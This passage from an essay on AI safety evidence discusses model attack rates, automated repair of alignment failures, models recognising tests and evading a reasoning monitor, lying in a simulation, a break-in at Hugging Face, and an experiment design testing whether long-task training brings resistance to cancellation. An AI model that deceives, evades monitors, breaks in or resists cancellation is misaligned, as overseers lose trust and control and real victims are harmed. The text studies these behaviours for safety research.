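The last two rows may be consistent despite appearing to conflict, because the institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 73%, the results would match the institute's figures without any difference in the models' tendency to attack. OpenAI's test may also resemble situations that the company had taught the newer model to handle after July. A model can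 learn to respect limits in the kind of case that once went wrong and still ignore them elsewhere.

### Ten corrected failures

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as "low". Anthropic has an obvious interest in a low rating, but it also has access to the model that outsiders lack. The rating covers this model in its present uses, with people still doing most of the work around it, and does not extend to successors that run the banks and the police.

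There is also evidence that developers can repair the faults they find. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors gave automated researchers ten alignment failures to correct, and the automated researchers corrected all ten. This supports the Mechanize founders' view that people will make AI safer by finding and fixing faults, and it suggests that AI could do some of the repairs.

Ten successes in ten attempts don't rule out a high failure rate. A method that failed one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row in about 6% of such experiments. A more important limit is that somebody had already found the faults the automated researchers were given to repair. They would not be given a misaligned aim that no test had revealed. The automated researchers would also need to be trustworthy, especially if they came from the same model as the system they were repairing.

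OpenAI's handling of its own models this autumn is a less clear-cut example. It found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before the release, held the model back and released a different one about seven weeks later. Between January and September, it also increased the recorded working time of its safety and alignment researchers by 77%. This is how trial and error should work while people are still in charge. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

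Models' ability to recognize tests weakens the reassuring results more than the alarming ones. A model that detects a test may behave well only because of the test, so good scores are harder to interpret. Bad scores can also mislead, because a model may treat an obvious simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt. That could explain some of the lying in Vending-Bench, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was real.

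### Separating skill from danger in an experiment

Plotting job scores against misconduct for a series of models would give only weak evidence about whether job skill causes misconduct. Later models also have more computing power, different training and stricter safety rules, and almost any two quantities that change steadily over time will appear connected. To isolate the effect of job skill, developers would have to vary it on purpose and keep the rest the same.

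A company could start with three copies of one model. It would train the first on long projects and reward it only for results. The second would get the same projects, but would lose its reward if it broke a rule or exceeded its authority, even when it succeeded. The third would get an equal amount of training on short tasks. Testers would then give all three copies unfamiliar jobs and measure how much of the work met a professional standard, counting cheating as failure.

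The testers would measure dangerous ability separately, in a sealed environment, and encourage each copy to do its best. They would need a third set of tests for conduct, covering how each copy responds to cancelled projects, forbidden shortcuts and offers of access it does not need. They should count attempts as well as successes, so that a copy that tries to misbehave and fails is not recorded as well behaved. They should also report the results with and without safeguards.

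If both copies trained on long projects resisted cancellation more than the third, that would support Soares's claim that skill at long tasks brings a troublesome kind of wanting. If only the copy rewarded for results resisted more, the reward would be the cause, and developers could train skilled workers without using that reward. The critics' case would be weaker still if all three behaved equally well while the first two became much better at their jobs. But a company would have to repeat the experiment on stronger models, which might benefit from misconduct.

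Detecting rare misconduct takes many test runs. If a copy commits no violation in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 1%. A firm that gave it a million assignments a day might then have 10,000 violations a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. The testers would also have to hide the test runs among ordinary assignments and check whether the models behaved differently when their reasoning mentioned a test. AI companies are best placed to do this, since they control the training and have the records of real work. Outside investigators would need access to both to confirm the result.
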